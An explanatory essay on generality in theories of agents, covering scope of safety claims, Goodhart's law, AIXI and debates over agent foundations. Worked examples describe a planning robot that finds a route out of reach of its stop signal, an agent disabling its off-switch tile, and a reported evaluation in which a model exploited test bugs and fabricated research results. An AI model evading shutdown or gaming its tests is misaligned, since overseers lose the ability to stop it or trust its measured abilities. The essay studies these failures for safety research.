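# Four kinds of generality in theories of agents: environments, designs, inputs and capability levels

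## What a general claim about agents ranges over

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Chess programs, warehouse robots and people are all agents in this sense. Theories of agents are meant to state what is true of agents in general, such as when they will learn how their surroundings work, when they will obey a stop command, and what they must know to do well. Researchers who want to keep AI systems under human control rely on these theories, and often praise them for being general or fault them for not being general enough. A claim can be general in at least four ways. It may hold in every environment an agent could be in, for every way of building an agent, on every input an agent could receive, or at every level of capability. Proving that a claim is general in one of these ways does not usually prove that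 it is general in another.

### The agent and its environment

The standard model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number that marks how good the agent's situation is, and the agent responds with an action. The full record up to a given moment is the history. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) illustrates the model with a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A right guess wins both coins, and a wrong one wins nothing. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. If the coins are fair, a guess of 1 is right half the time, while 0 and 2 are each right a quarter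 of the time, so the best player always guesses 1.

A policy, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. An environment, written μ, gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history and the agent's latest action. Together they determine the agent's expected total reward, V(π, μ). Whether an agent does well in an environment also depends on how long the run is. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds it trails by 900 to 936.

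The model does not describe the inside of the agent, so π could describe a computer program, a function that no computer can calculate, or a human pushing buttons. An agent's design is how it is built, and different designs can produce the same policy. In the coin game, one player might have the answer "1" wired in while another works out the odds of fair coins each round, and both will always make the same guess. A player who keeps a tally and switches to 2 if heads keep turning up has a different policy, although a short test with fair coins might never reveal it.

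Reward and safety are separate below. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of small test worlds that score an agent on both the reward it sees and a hidden "performance function", which records what the designers wanted. An agent can earn a high reward and still score badly on the performance function.

The line between agent and environment is also less firm than the notation makes it look. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out that a real agent is inside its environment, is smaller than it, is made of the same sort of parts and has no clean input and output channels. Whoever builds the model therefore has to decide where to draw the line, and that decision changes what a claim covers. For example, a mechanism for interrupting a robot is part of the environment in one of the worlds of Leike and colleagues, where it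 is a floor tile that may freeze the agent. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong treat it as part of the agent, as an override that temporarily replaces the agent's policy. "Safe in every environment" would cover faulty stop mechanisms only if they counted as part of the environment.

### General agents and general claims

Legg and Hutter sum up intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They give the example of chess with altered rules. Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM machine built for chess, would be useless until engineers reworked it. Generality in this sense is a property of an agent's competence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) restates the formal version, which scores an agent by its expected reward over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. In this version,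 AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run, sets the upper limit.

The generality of a claim, or its scope, is the range of cases for which somebody asserts that the claim holds. It doesn't depend on how general the agents themselves are. For example, "Every chess program that searches the whole game tree plays perfectly" is a general claim about very narrow agents. "This language model refused this request on Tuesday" is a narrow claim, even though the model may be able to write code, translate Finnish and plan a holiday.

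The two kinds of generality are easiest to confuse when a result has both. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that accept goals assembled from smaller goals. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine through a fixed sequence of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The agent's generality is a condition on its competence. For every goal that chains together at most n sub-goals, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy could have. With δ at 0.1, if the best policy reaches a goal 80% of the time, this agent must reach it at least 72% of the time. By the theorem, anyone who has the agent's policy can use it to work out an approximate model of how the environment responds to actions.

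That theorem applies to every agent that meets the condition, whatever its architecture or training, in every environment with finitely many states, unchanging rules and a way to get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to the conditions named in its title. Raising n or lowering δ restricts the claim to agents with more general competence, which makes the claim itself less general because fewer agents qualify.

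The kind of general claim a theory of agents needs to make depends on what the theory is for. *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?*, a forum post, distinguishes designing an agent that performs well in as many environments as possible from describing agents that already exist, including humans. A designer can settle for an existence result, a proof that at least one agent with the wanted properties is possible. Someone who wants to predict agents that other people build needs a characterisation result, a proof that every agent meeting some condition has a further property.

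### Four sentences of one form

Let d be a design, c a capability level (how well the agent can predict, search and plan, with its goal held fixed), μ an environment and x an input, meaning one particular observation, prompt or history. Safe(d, c, μ, x) means that an agent of design d at capability level c, in environment μ, acts safely when it receives x. Safe(d, c, μ) means that the agent acts safely on all the inputs that come up in an ordinary run in μ. A small zero marks a fixed value, and ∀ means "for every".

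| Scope | In words | In notation |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | For every environment in the class M, the agent is safe. | ∀μ ∈ M: Safe(d₀, c₀, μ) |
| Design | For every design in the class D, the agent is safe. | ∀d ∈ D: Safe(d, c₀, μ₀) |
| Input | For every input in the set X, the agent is safe. | ∀x ∈ X: Safe(d₀, c₀, μ₀, x) |
| Capability | For every capability level in the range C, the agent is safe. | ∀c ∈ C: Safe(d₀, c, μ₀) |

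A claim can contain more than one "for every", as the theorem of Richens and colleagues does for designs and environments. Each "every" ranges over a class, which authors sometimes state only once, early on. Legg and Hutter's "every environment" means every computable environment. They considered allowing all probability rules of the right form but rejected this because some of those rules have no finite description and most have too little structure for an agent to learn anything. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), fixes a countable set of environments and assumes that the true environment is one of them. He calls this assumption weak as long as the set is large enough.

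Policy documents also make general claims about agents, usually without stating the class of agents they cover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions "at any point", with the agent unable to tamper with the mechanism. "At any point" reads most naturally as a claim about inputs, meaning that the stop works whatever has happened so far. The part about tampering is in effect a claim about capability, since the same passage warns that a sufficiently capable agent may get around a shutdown.

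### Why the order of "for every" and "there is" matters

An agent must choose once between two doors, each leading to a room with no exit. In one world, the room behind the left door gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the room behind the right door gives 0. In the other world, the rewards are swapped. The agent cannot tell beforehand which world it is in. Hutter calls this example HeavenHell in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*; it comes from his earlier paper *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

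For each world there is a perfect policy. "Go left" earns m over m steps in the first world, and "go right" earns m in the second. With ∃ for "there is", and with M containing just these two worlds:

∀μ ∈ M ∃π: V(π, μ) = m (true)

∃π ∀μ ∈ M: V(π, μ) = m (false)

The two sentences use the same symbols in a different order. In the true one, the policy comes after the world, so each world may have a different policy, while the false one requires a single policy for both worlds. Whichever door that policy picks, it earns nothing in one of the worlds. Choosing at random does not make the sentence true either, because a policy that goes left with probability p earns pm on average in one world and (1 − p)m in the other, and the smaller of these is at most m/2.

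Learning does not help either. After one step the agent knows which world it is in, but if it chose badly it is in a trap, a state from which it can never recover the reward it could have had. In the coin game, the right guess also depends on the world (which way the coins lean, and how far), but a wrong guess loses only one round. A player who keeps a tally will settle on the best guess for almost any pair of coins, so one policy comes close to the best average in all of those worlds. Even if every world has a policy that does well in it, whether a single policy does well in all of them depends on which worlds the class contains.

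Claims about safety need the same care. Orseau and Armstrong want an agent that learns its task as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. An agent that is always stopped at some spot may never explore what lies beyond it, so they put a ceiling on the probability that an interruption takes effect and let the ceiling rise to 1 over time. They call an agent safely interruptible if, for any rule about when to interrupt and any behaviour to impose, some rising ceiling lets it learn in this way. The ceiling may depend on the rule. For Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, they prove a stronger result in finite worlds without traps, because the formula for one of their ceilings, 1 − c′/log t (where t is the time step and c′ is a constant), does not involve the interruption rule.

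Richens and colleagues also give a single procedure for extracting a world model from an agent's policy, and it works for every agent and environment in their class. This is a stronger result than showing that some such procedure exists for each competent agent, since the procedure could then differ from one agent to the next.

### A robot that must halt

These problems are often set in warehouses. Orseau and Armstrong's robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. But half the time it rains and a human has to shut the robot down outside, so it has reason to learn to stay indoors. The robot below is simpler. It drives boxes to a loading bay, and an operator has a stop button. The safety condition is that whenever the operator presses the button, the robot stands still from the next step on. This condition applies even if the signal doesn't reach the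 robot.

A robot's controller listens to eight radio channels, each on or off, and follows a fixed rule of standing still whenever channel 3 is on. In the robot's own building, the stop button switches on channel 3. That channel is on in 128 of the 256 possible readings, and an engineer can test them all. The claim about inputs, that the robot stands still on every reading that means "stop", is true without exception. Then the company moves the robot to a second building, where the stop button switches on channel 5 and channel 3 belongs to the charging dock's lights. The operator presses the button and the robot drives on. The policy is the same and the engineer has already tested these readings, but different readings mean "stop" in the new environment. An installer can make the rule work in any such building by changing the channel number, but no single rule of this kind works in all of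 them.

A different controller can pass where the fixed rule failed and fail where it passed. Suppose that on its first day in any building the operator presses the button once, and the controller records which channel changed. After that it halts in every building where the button has a channel of its own. Suppose also that it has a camera and treats printed floor signs as instructions, and that a box with the word RESUME on its label would set it moving again after a stop. None of the buildings has a box like that. The robot is safe in every ordinary run in every building, and there is an input on which it is unsafe. (Widen the class of environments to include a building where such boxes are common, and the environment claim fails as well. Inputs come from environments, so a broad enough claim about environments takes in many inputs.)

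An example of generality over capability levels needs a robot that plans. Suppose the robot earns 50 for a delivery and loses 1 for each step it drives. Its planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead and picks the route with the highest expected reward. One route to the bay is a corridor that takes 8 steps, but on half of all trips the operator presses stop when the robot is four steps in, and the trip ends there. The other route takes 14 steps and runs behind steel shelving that blocks the radio stop signal.

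| Steps the planner looks ahead | What it finds | Expected reward | When the operator presses stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | no route to the bay, so it stays put | 0 | it is standing still already |
| 8 to 13 | the corridor | ½ × 42 + ½ × (−4) = 19 | it halts |
| 14 or more | the corridor and the detour; it takes the detour | 50 − 14 = 36 | the signal does not arrive, and it drives on |

The goal stays the same, and the number of steps is the only part of the program that changes. The robot passes every test at a depth of 13 or below. At a depth of 14, it still halts whenever it receives a signal, but it has found a route on which it receives none.

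Leike and colleagues published a similar case, the off-switch world. On the way to the goal, the agent has to cross a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing it until the episode ends at step 100, but a button off to one side disables the tile. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step, so a direct route of n steps is worth about −25 − n/2 on average, while a route of m steps by way of the button is worth 50 − m. The button is the better choice when m is less than 75 + n/2. On a board of at most ten cells by ten, a detour of a few steps loses few points compared with the risk of being frozen.

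The remaining kind of generality is over designs. The Singapore Consensus advises developers to build stop mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop. In the warehouse, this could be a circuit that cuts the motor as soon as the signal arrives, without involving the planner. Let D be all the controllers that have such a circuit and search for the highest-reward route, and fix their look-ahead at ten steps. They may come from different firms and run quite different search programs, but they all take the corridor, the signal reaches the circuit, and the motor stops. The claim therefore holds for every design in D. At fourteen steps it fails for the same designs, because the signal never reaches the circuit. It also fails at ten steps if we expand D to include every program that fits on the robot's computer, since one of those programs is hard-coded to take the detour.

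A robot that never moves passes all four. Doing nothing is also safe in the test worlds of Leike and colleagues, who let an agent that does nothing score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely.

### "Every" and the reachable set

A general claim can also cover only the reachable set instead of every case. The reachable set contains the cases that can actually arise, given the world, the developers and whoever is searching for failures. For environments, the claim is written with ∀μ ∈ R instead of ∀μ ∈ M, where R contains only the environments that can arise. Claims about designs, inputs and capability levels can be restricted in the same way.

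For the warehouse robot, the reachable buildings might be the three that the company owns. If channels 3 and 4 share a relay and are never on together, 192 of the 256 readings are reachable. If the onboard computer can look at most 12 steps ahead in the time it has, the bad row of the table is currently unreachable.

Researchers often work with limits of this sort without using the term. Orseau and Armstrong require only that interruption work in the ways the designers specify, not that anyone be able to interrupt their agent at any time. On competence, Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows how far the two standards can diverge. Any agent that does better than Hutter's universal agent in one environment does worse in another. But Hibbard writes that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by the universal agent, because other agents start with a good deal of knowledge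 about Earth. Google's car software would do better than the universal agent on the road and worse in environments unrelated to driving. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, a forum post that its author describes as incoherent in its present state, raises a useful question about any alignment strategy: how different are the universes in which it would work? The strategy might need our physics, or only our mathematics.

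A claim about the reachable set is logically weaker than a claim about every case, and usually easier to establish. But it requires someone to know which cases are in the set, and these change. A faster computer makes look-ahead 14 reachable. The RESUME label would never appear on an ordinary day in the warehouse, but it becomes reachable as soon as someone who wants the robot to ignore its stop button works out what to print.

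## The robustness argument for a general theory of agents

Whoever prints RESUME on a box has searched for a case that the robot's builders missed. An AI system could also reach such cases through its own search, as the planning robot did when it looked far enough ahead to find the route behind the shelving. This possibility motivates much of agent foundations, a field whose researchers try to work out mathematically what agents are and how they reason, largely without studying any particular AI system. They hope to use the results for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Their argument for a general theory runs roughly like this:

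1. Future AI systems will be stronger than any we can test now, and different from them.
2. Strong optimisation exploits any gap between a formal measure and what people meant by it.
3. So the concepts used in alignment must keep working beyond the cases that anyone has examined.
4. So a theory of agents should cover agents as generally as possible.

The first two are claims about the world, and the third follows from them if developers can't afford to discover the failures one by one. The fourth is harder to pin down, because "as generally as possible" leaves open which cases the theory should cover. Suppose a researcher has a definition of obeying a stop command that works for one warehouse robot in one building. She could extend it to every building, to every make of controller, to every radio reading and printed label, or to every depth of look-ahead. The word "stronger" in the first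 premise points to capability levels, and "different" points to designs. The second premise suggests inputs as well, because a thorough search turns up unusual ones. Extending it in one of these ways need not extend it in another: the circuit that cuts the motor was enough for every controller that looked ten steps ahead, but not for those that looked fourteen. (Scott Garrabrant's term for a proposal that survives changes in capability is "robustness to scale".)

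### Goodhart's law

John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) explains the argument to newcomers, although Wentworth thinks his essay mostly fails to convey the intuitions behind it. He begins with a plan he calls obviously stupid. People label plans and outcomes as good or bad, and developers train an AI to pursue the good ones. This can go wrong in two ways. People will label some bad things as good, so training rewards whatever looks good to them. Or the system may learn an aim that merely coincided with the good labels during training. Wentworth compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced humans who use condoms.

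He grants that neither problem is obviously that bad while conditions stay close to those in training. They become bad under optimisation pressure, meaning a thorough search for options that score highly on a given measure. He gives the story of a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the number of nails, the factory made tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, the factory made lumps of steel. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a proxy stops being a good proxy once people optimise for it.

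The damage depends on how thorough the search is. Suppose the factory has a tonne of steel. It can make 10,000 nails of 100 grams or a million of 1 gram, and the million scores a hundred times higher. A manager who compares only the usual sizes will choose the smallest of them, which builders can still use. With the same steel and the same measure, a manager who considers every possible size will end up making thumbtacks.

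"Any gap" in the second premise is therefore too strong. A gap does harm only if the search can reach it and gains by doing so. But the people who write the measure usually don't know in advance which gaps those are, and the stronger the search, the less they can count on it to miss them.

### True Names and the radio leak

Wentworth disputes the common view that nobody can escape Goodhart's law because every formal measure is an imperfect proxy. His counterexample comes from electronics. Engineers worry that an adversary could learn what is happening inside a secure device from the radio signal it gives off, so they design the device to make the correlation between the leaked signal and the internal signals zero. An adversary later extracts information using fourth-order statistics, which are averages of products of four quantities. If the engineers had instead made the mutual information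 zero, no adversary could have learned anything about the internal signals from the leaked one, however clever the method. Wentworth calls a formulation that holds up in this way a "True Name".

A small case shows how the two conditions come apart. Let the internal signal X be −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The leaked signal Y has the same size as X, but a fair coin decides its sign. These are the probabilities of each pair:

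| | Y = −2 | Y = −1 | Y = 1 | Y = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = −2 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| X = −1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| X = 2 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |

X and Y are uncorrelated because each averages 0 and so does their product, which is 4, −4, 1 or −1 with equal probability. The third-order averages, of X²Y and XY², are 0 too. The pattern only appears at fourth order, where X²Y² averages (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5. If X² and Y² were unrelated, it would average 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, because each of them averages 2.5.

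Mutual information compares the probability of each pair with what it would be if X and Y were independent:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Each of the eight possible pairs has probability 1/8, compared with 1/16 under independence. Each therefore contributes ⅛ × log₂ 2 = ⅛, and the total is 1 bit. After a reading of 2 or −2, the adversary knows that X is either 2 or −2, so the best guess at X is right half the time, up from a quarter.

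To close the leak, the engineers can use a second coin flip to set the size of Y. All sixteen pairs then have probability 1/16, so every logarithm is 0 and the mutual information is 0. The four values of X remain equally likely whatever the reading, so an adversary would guess right only a quarter of the time, however much computing power it had.

The guarantee covers only the variables that X and Y stand for. If each radio burst repeats the previous internal value, and successive values are independent, then the mutual information between X and Y at any one moment is zero, yet the adversary still reads the whole secret one step late. To rule this out, the engineers need zero mutual information between the full sequence of internal values and the full sequence of radio bursts. Even that wouldn't rule out leaks through the device's heat or power consumption.

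The guarantee is also narrower than "general" suggests. It covers every adversary, however capable, and every reading, but only one device. The engineers didn't need a general theory of electronic equipment, yet Wentworth goes on to recommend something closer to a general theory. A True Name, he writes, should show up in many instances of a concept, so researchers should compare instances and abstract out what they share. His test is to prove, and check empirically, that systems meeting the formal conditions also have the other properties people expect, which would be a characterisation result ranging over designs. This is sensible advice on where to look, since a definition that fits bacteria, markets and neural networks is less likely to be an accident of one of them. But the leak example does not show that a robust concept has to cover many designs.

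Wentworth's list of wanted True Names includes human values (or some pointer from which one could derive them), corrigibility, optimisation, goals, world models and abstraction. He acknowledges that competitive markets and reputation largely solved the problem of bad nails long before anyone had a mathematics of either, and that one-time pad encryption looked secure before anyone could prove it. Alignment researchers might therefore also stumble on something that works. He answers that people also got markets and encryption wrong by accident, repeatedly and often disastrously. Without the formal account, someone can't tell which parts of a working method are essential, and the alignment failures he has in mind look fine at first glance.

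### A model that exploited its tests

There is now evidence for the second premise besides the stories about nails. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR uses a set of tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. The set has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It counts a model as cheating when the model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

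| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| as failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| as missing data | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. R&D World reports that OpenAI also acknowledges, in its documentation for GPT-5.6, that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

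This is a good example of the gap in the second premise. The test designers used the score as a proxy for whether the model could do the work, but the model often raised the score without doing the work as intended. The example is weaker evidence that the problem grows with capability. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat, and it judged that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

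The report is also relevant to the first premise, because it describes how testing could become less informative. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. But METR says it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer such tendencies, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

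### Highly reliable agent designs

The longest-running dispute over the robustness argument concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which made "highly reliable agent designs" a central part of its research programme. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* calls for agents that behave as intended "even in situations never envisioned by the programmers". Supporters and critics argued for years without settling what the work was supposed to achieve. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) sorted the case for this work into four arguments.

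| Argument | What the research should deliver | Who has argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | some understanding that is useful for safety, with no claim that this work matters most | Wei Dai |
| Deconfusion | clearer thinking about agency, without which alignment is hopeless | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger, Nate Soares, Abram Demski |
| Precise specification | a theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up | Demski, who thinks it possible |
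| Prediction | a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any given agent will do | Wentworth |

Incidental utility is the easiest to defend. The main objection is that a better understanding of agents might speed up the building of powerful AI more than it helps safety. Dai cited this as one reason he stopped working on decision theory.

Precise specification and prediction need different kinds of generality. Rice and Manheim treat precise specification as a "there is" claim, since it needs at least one advanced AI system that people can understand and predict. They treat prediction as a "for every" claim, since it needs a theory that works for whatever systems anyone builds, including ones whose internal reasoning nobody understands. They conclude that prediction is much more demanding.

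*Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, a forum post, similarly distinguishes two branches of the field. Normative work studies how an ideal agent would reason, and includes decision theory and logical induction (a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them). Descriptive work aims at understanding the agents we actually come across. At its most ambitious, it would let someone work out an agent's goals and picture of the world from the weights of a neural network or a cell-by-cell model of a squirrel.

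A commenter on the post disputes that the second task is just a harder version of the first. Writing a perfect chess program is a different job from summarising how an arbitrary program plays, and someone could attempt the summary without knowing the rules. This objection seems right. A proof that one ideal agent is safe would not help anyone read the squirrel, and a method for reading the squirrel might not help anyone design an ideal agent. The post also reports that hope of building an aligned system by hand from normative theory has faded, because conventional AI has advanced so quickly that the theory would probably arrive too late.

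### Would the theory reach real systems?

Daniel Dewey led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of MIRI. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), he agreed that existing formal accounts of reasoning are incomplete and that mistakes in powerful systems could do serious harm, but he doubted that MIRI's agent design work would fix this. AIXI and Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, are close to what MIRI was looking for, but neither seemed to him to have been applicable to real AI systems. He also thought that any exact description of good reasoning might be too demanding for a practical system to follow.

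MIRI's side answered that designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and that even small mistakes could be catastrophic in an advanced system. Soares added that he expected the work to give general help with many kinds of failure. For example, a basic grasp of counterfactual reasoning (working out what would happen if one acted differently) would make the first very capable systems easier to understand. This reply softens Dewey's objection, since people can learn from AIXI without running it. But it also gives up the exact theory and relies on deconfusion instead, and Rohin Shah attacked that version of the argument.

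Shah claims that people can use an imprecise theory to build things one level above it, but hardly ever two. Programmers can write "x + y" without thinking about machine code because addition almost never fails. Engineers built search engines on top of logic gates in this way, through many layers, and no one could explain a search engine by talking only about gates. MIRI's theory would have to change machine learning, which would then have to produce a safe advanced system. Rice and Manheim report that Shah expected the theories to remain too imprecise for that. He had only weak confidence in this view.

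Demski replied that high confidence doesn't require a precise model of everything. In computer security, it comes from an argument with few assumptions, each very likely, and a defence that depends on an exact model of the attacker is usually bad. Shah answered that those few assumptions still have to be about the system people actually build. The radio leak supports both points. The engineers' guarantee needs no model of the adversary, but it applies to the real device only if the device's leak is independent of its internal signals.

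Another participant pointed out that computers keep working when individual transistors fail, because the layers above allow for some failures. A theory of agents with known margins of error might support further layers in the same way. Shah agreed in principle but doubted that the margins would be narrow enough to be useful, since theories of why deep learning generalises rarely have narrow ones.

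### Momentum or fitness

This reflects a disagreement about what kind of thing intelligence is. Richard Ngo compared momentum, which can be defined in a short equation, with evolutionary fitness. Fitness is just as important to biology, but no simple formula gives the fitness of a particular animal, because it depends on the whole animal and its surroundings. Ngo called the view that intelligence is more like momentum "realism about rationality", and he linked his doubts about agent foundations to his doubts about that view.

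Demski placed his own position closer to fitness than to momentum, but replied that biologists had still been right to want a theory of evolution. Shah countered that a researcher who wants to know how antidepressants work should study animals that take them, rather than fitness in general. Demski saw this as a point about timescales. Evolution is slow, so it matters little to most practical work, but people who sent out seed ships to make nearby planets habitable over geological time would need to understand it very well.

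Ngo later restated his objection as a question about the limit of increasing intelligence. People can agree that one agent is more intelligent than another without agreeing that perfect intelligence exists, just as "perfect fitness" may mean nothing. If perfect intelligence is also meaningless, theorems about ideally rational agents may be of little use for understanding the systems people are worried about. This dispute is about capability levels, specifically whether a result proved for agents at the top of the range also holds for those in the middle. Demski partly agreed, but he objected to Ngo counting logical induction as a theory of the limit, because its main contribution was to deal with reasoners with limited computing power.

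In a comment on a 2025 essay by Alex Altair, Ngo wrote that his position had changed dramatically and that he now endorsed something very close to rationality realism.

### Whether the field needs experiments

Altair's essay, *Agent foundations* (2025), tries to explain why researchers like him do not run experiments. They want to understand powerful agents, which don't exist yet and which he expects to be deadly by default. He writes that existing models don't display the phenomenon they want to study. He already has a lifetime of experience with agents but lacks an understanding of it. He compares the work to the theory of computation, much of which people developed before they had computers.

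The longest reply came from an anonymous commenter, who pointed out that researchers have two kinds of partly agentic system to study: humans, and AI models that anyone can query cheaply. If a theory explains nothing about either, the commenter saw no reason to trust it about the first really powerful AI. The commenter also thought the comparison with computation looked like a selection effect, since people remember the few ideas that turned out to have a neat formal theory and forget the many that didn't. A commenter who uses the name aysja answered that most experiments yield nothing useful either, and that many of science's basic concepts, including Turing machines and information theory, came from pure thought. The anonymous commenter responded that the successful theories survived because scientists then tested them hard.

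Altair clarified that he had meant experiments in the narrow sense, such as training a neural network. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions match reality, but after a little over three years he does not yet have a theory to test. In another reply he said that he was aiming for testable predictions about current and near-future systems, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that existing models don't display what he studies. That claim is also less convincing since METR's report of June 2026, which describes a model that reasoned about its test environment and exploited it often enough to spoil the measurement. The model may not be the kind of agent Altair has in mind, but a theory of optimisation ought to explain at least some of its behaviour.

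One commenter, Cole Wyeth, correctly predicted from the theory of ideal induction that language models would be reasonably good, without further training, at predicting data drawn from the distribution the theory is based on. He described the link to the theory as very loose.

A forum exchange in June 2026 discussed the popular compromise that agent foundations is worthwhile but needs more empirical grounding. The opening argument was that this position makes no sense. If people can understand agency apart from any particular agent, the result will be a self-contained body of concepts and proofs, and experiments will add no more to it than building computers added to computability theory. If they can't, the field doesn't exist, and experiments should address whatever questions remain.

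The argument is right about proofs, since no experiment could make a theorem about agents more valid. But an engineer who wants to use the theorem has to examine her system to learn whether it meets the theorem's conditions. In the leak example, likewise, a proof covers the mathematics of independence, but someone has to check the device with an antenna. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, a post from the same month, makes the comparison with computation more precise. Turing machines define what is computable, and complexity classes sort the computable problems by difficulty. The claim that only the easier classes are practical is about our universe, and what a particular chip does depends on its physics. The post's question is which of these levels a theory of agents would belong to.

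One reply in the exchange accepted that the theory could be valid without experiments but insisted that, to solve alignment, it must describe the AI systems that exist today. The response was that describing them would be the most satisfying outcome but might not be necessary. Chemists can't characterise every possible compound, but they know enough to make simpler materials that will contain the ones they don't understand. Similarly, people might understand some agents that are more powerful than today's but simpler in structure, and use them to guard against the rest. In theory, the plan only requires showing that such agents exist, but somebody would have to build them before others built dangerous agents that nobody understands.

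## Performing well in every environment

AIXI is an idealised agent that is simple in structure and more powerful than anything people could build. It sets the upper limit on expected reward over all computable environments. Even AIXI cannot do well in every environment, as the example of the two doors with no exit shows. Its expected reward depends on how much weight each environment is given, and there is no neutral way to choose those weights.

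### Scoring an agent over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* gives each policy π a score, written Υ(π):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the class E

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. The class E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. This includes environments that involve chance. A program can't predict the tosses in the coin game, but it can calculate their odds, so the game belongs to E if its prizes shrink fast enough to keep the total within 1. Legg and Hutter defend the restriction to computable environments by pointing out that standard physics contains no law that a computer couldn't simulate, given enough time.

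K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on which computer runs the program, so Legg and Hutter fix one in advance and call it the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop. Most long, irregular strings have high complexity because they far outnumber short programs. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million, and one with a 30-bit description about one in a billion.

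The set of environments, E, is infinite, so some environments must count for more than others. If they all had the same positive weight, the weights would add up to infinity. Under any weighting with a finite total, some finite list of environments accounts for at least 99% of the weight, so an agent's score over "every environment" is mostly its score on that list.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but its fifth is 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same preference for simplicity on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence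 and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The appeal does not explain why someone who wants to know how well an agent will do in hospitals and warehouses should care most about environments that short programs can describe, even if the razor is a good guide to which hypothesis is true.

The weight depends on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. An environment full of intricate patterns would have a small weight even if it gave the maximum reward whatever the agent did.

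Deep Blue gets a low score because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner, which keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action and usually repeats the best one. This learner considers only the next reward, so it can miss a larger one later. In one of their examples, an agent at a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down for a larger one in the next round. Resting for the first two rounds earns 3/64 in total, while climbing and then sliding earns 1/4. The basic learner will rest, except when it tries something at random, whereas an agent that looks two rounds ahead will climb.

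Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic look-up table of prepared answers would score as highly as a clever program with the same policy. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that it is hard to build a practical test from the score, because no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity K of every environment.

### What AIXI does

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible Υ. It starts by giving each environment μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)). After every round, it multiplies each weight by the probability of what just happened under that environment, so an environment in which the latest observation was impossible gets a weight of zero. For every plan it could follow from then on, it averages the expected reward over the remaining environments by weight, and it takes the first action of the plan with the highest average.

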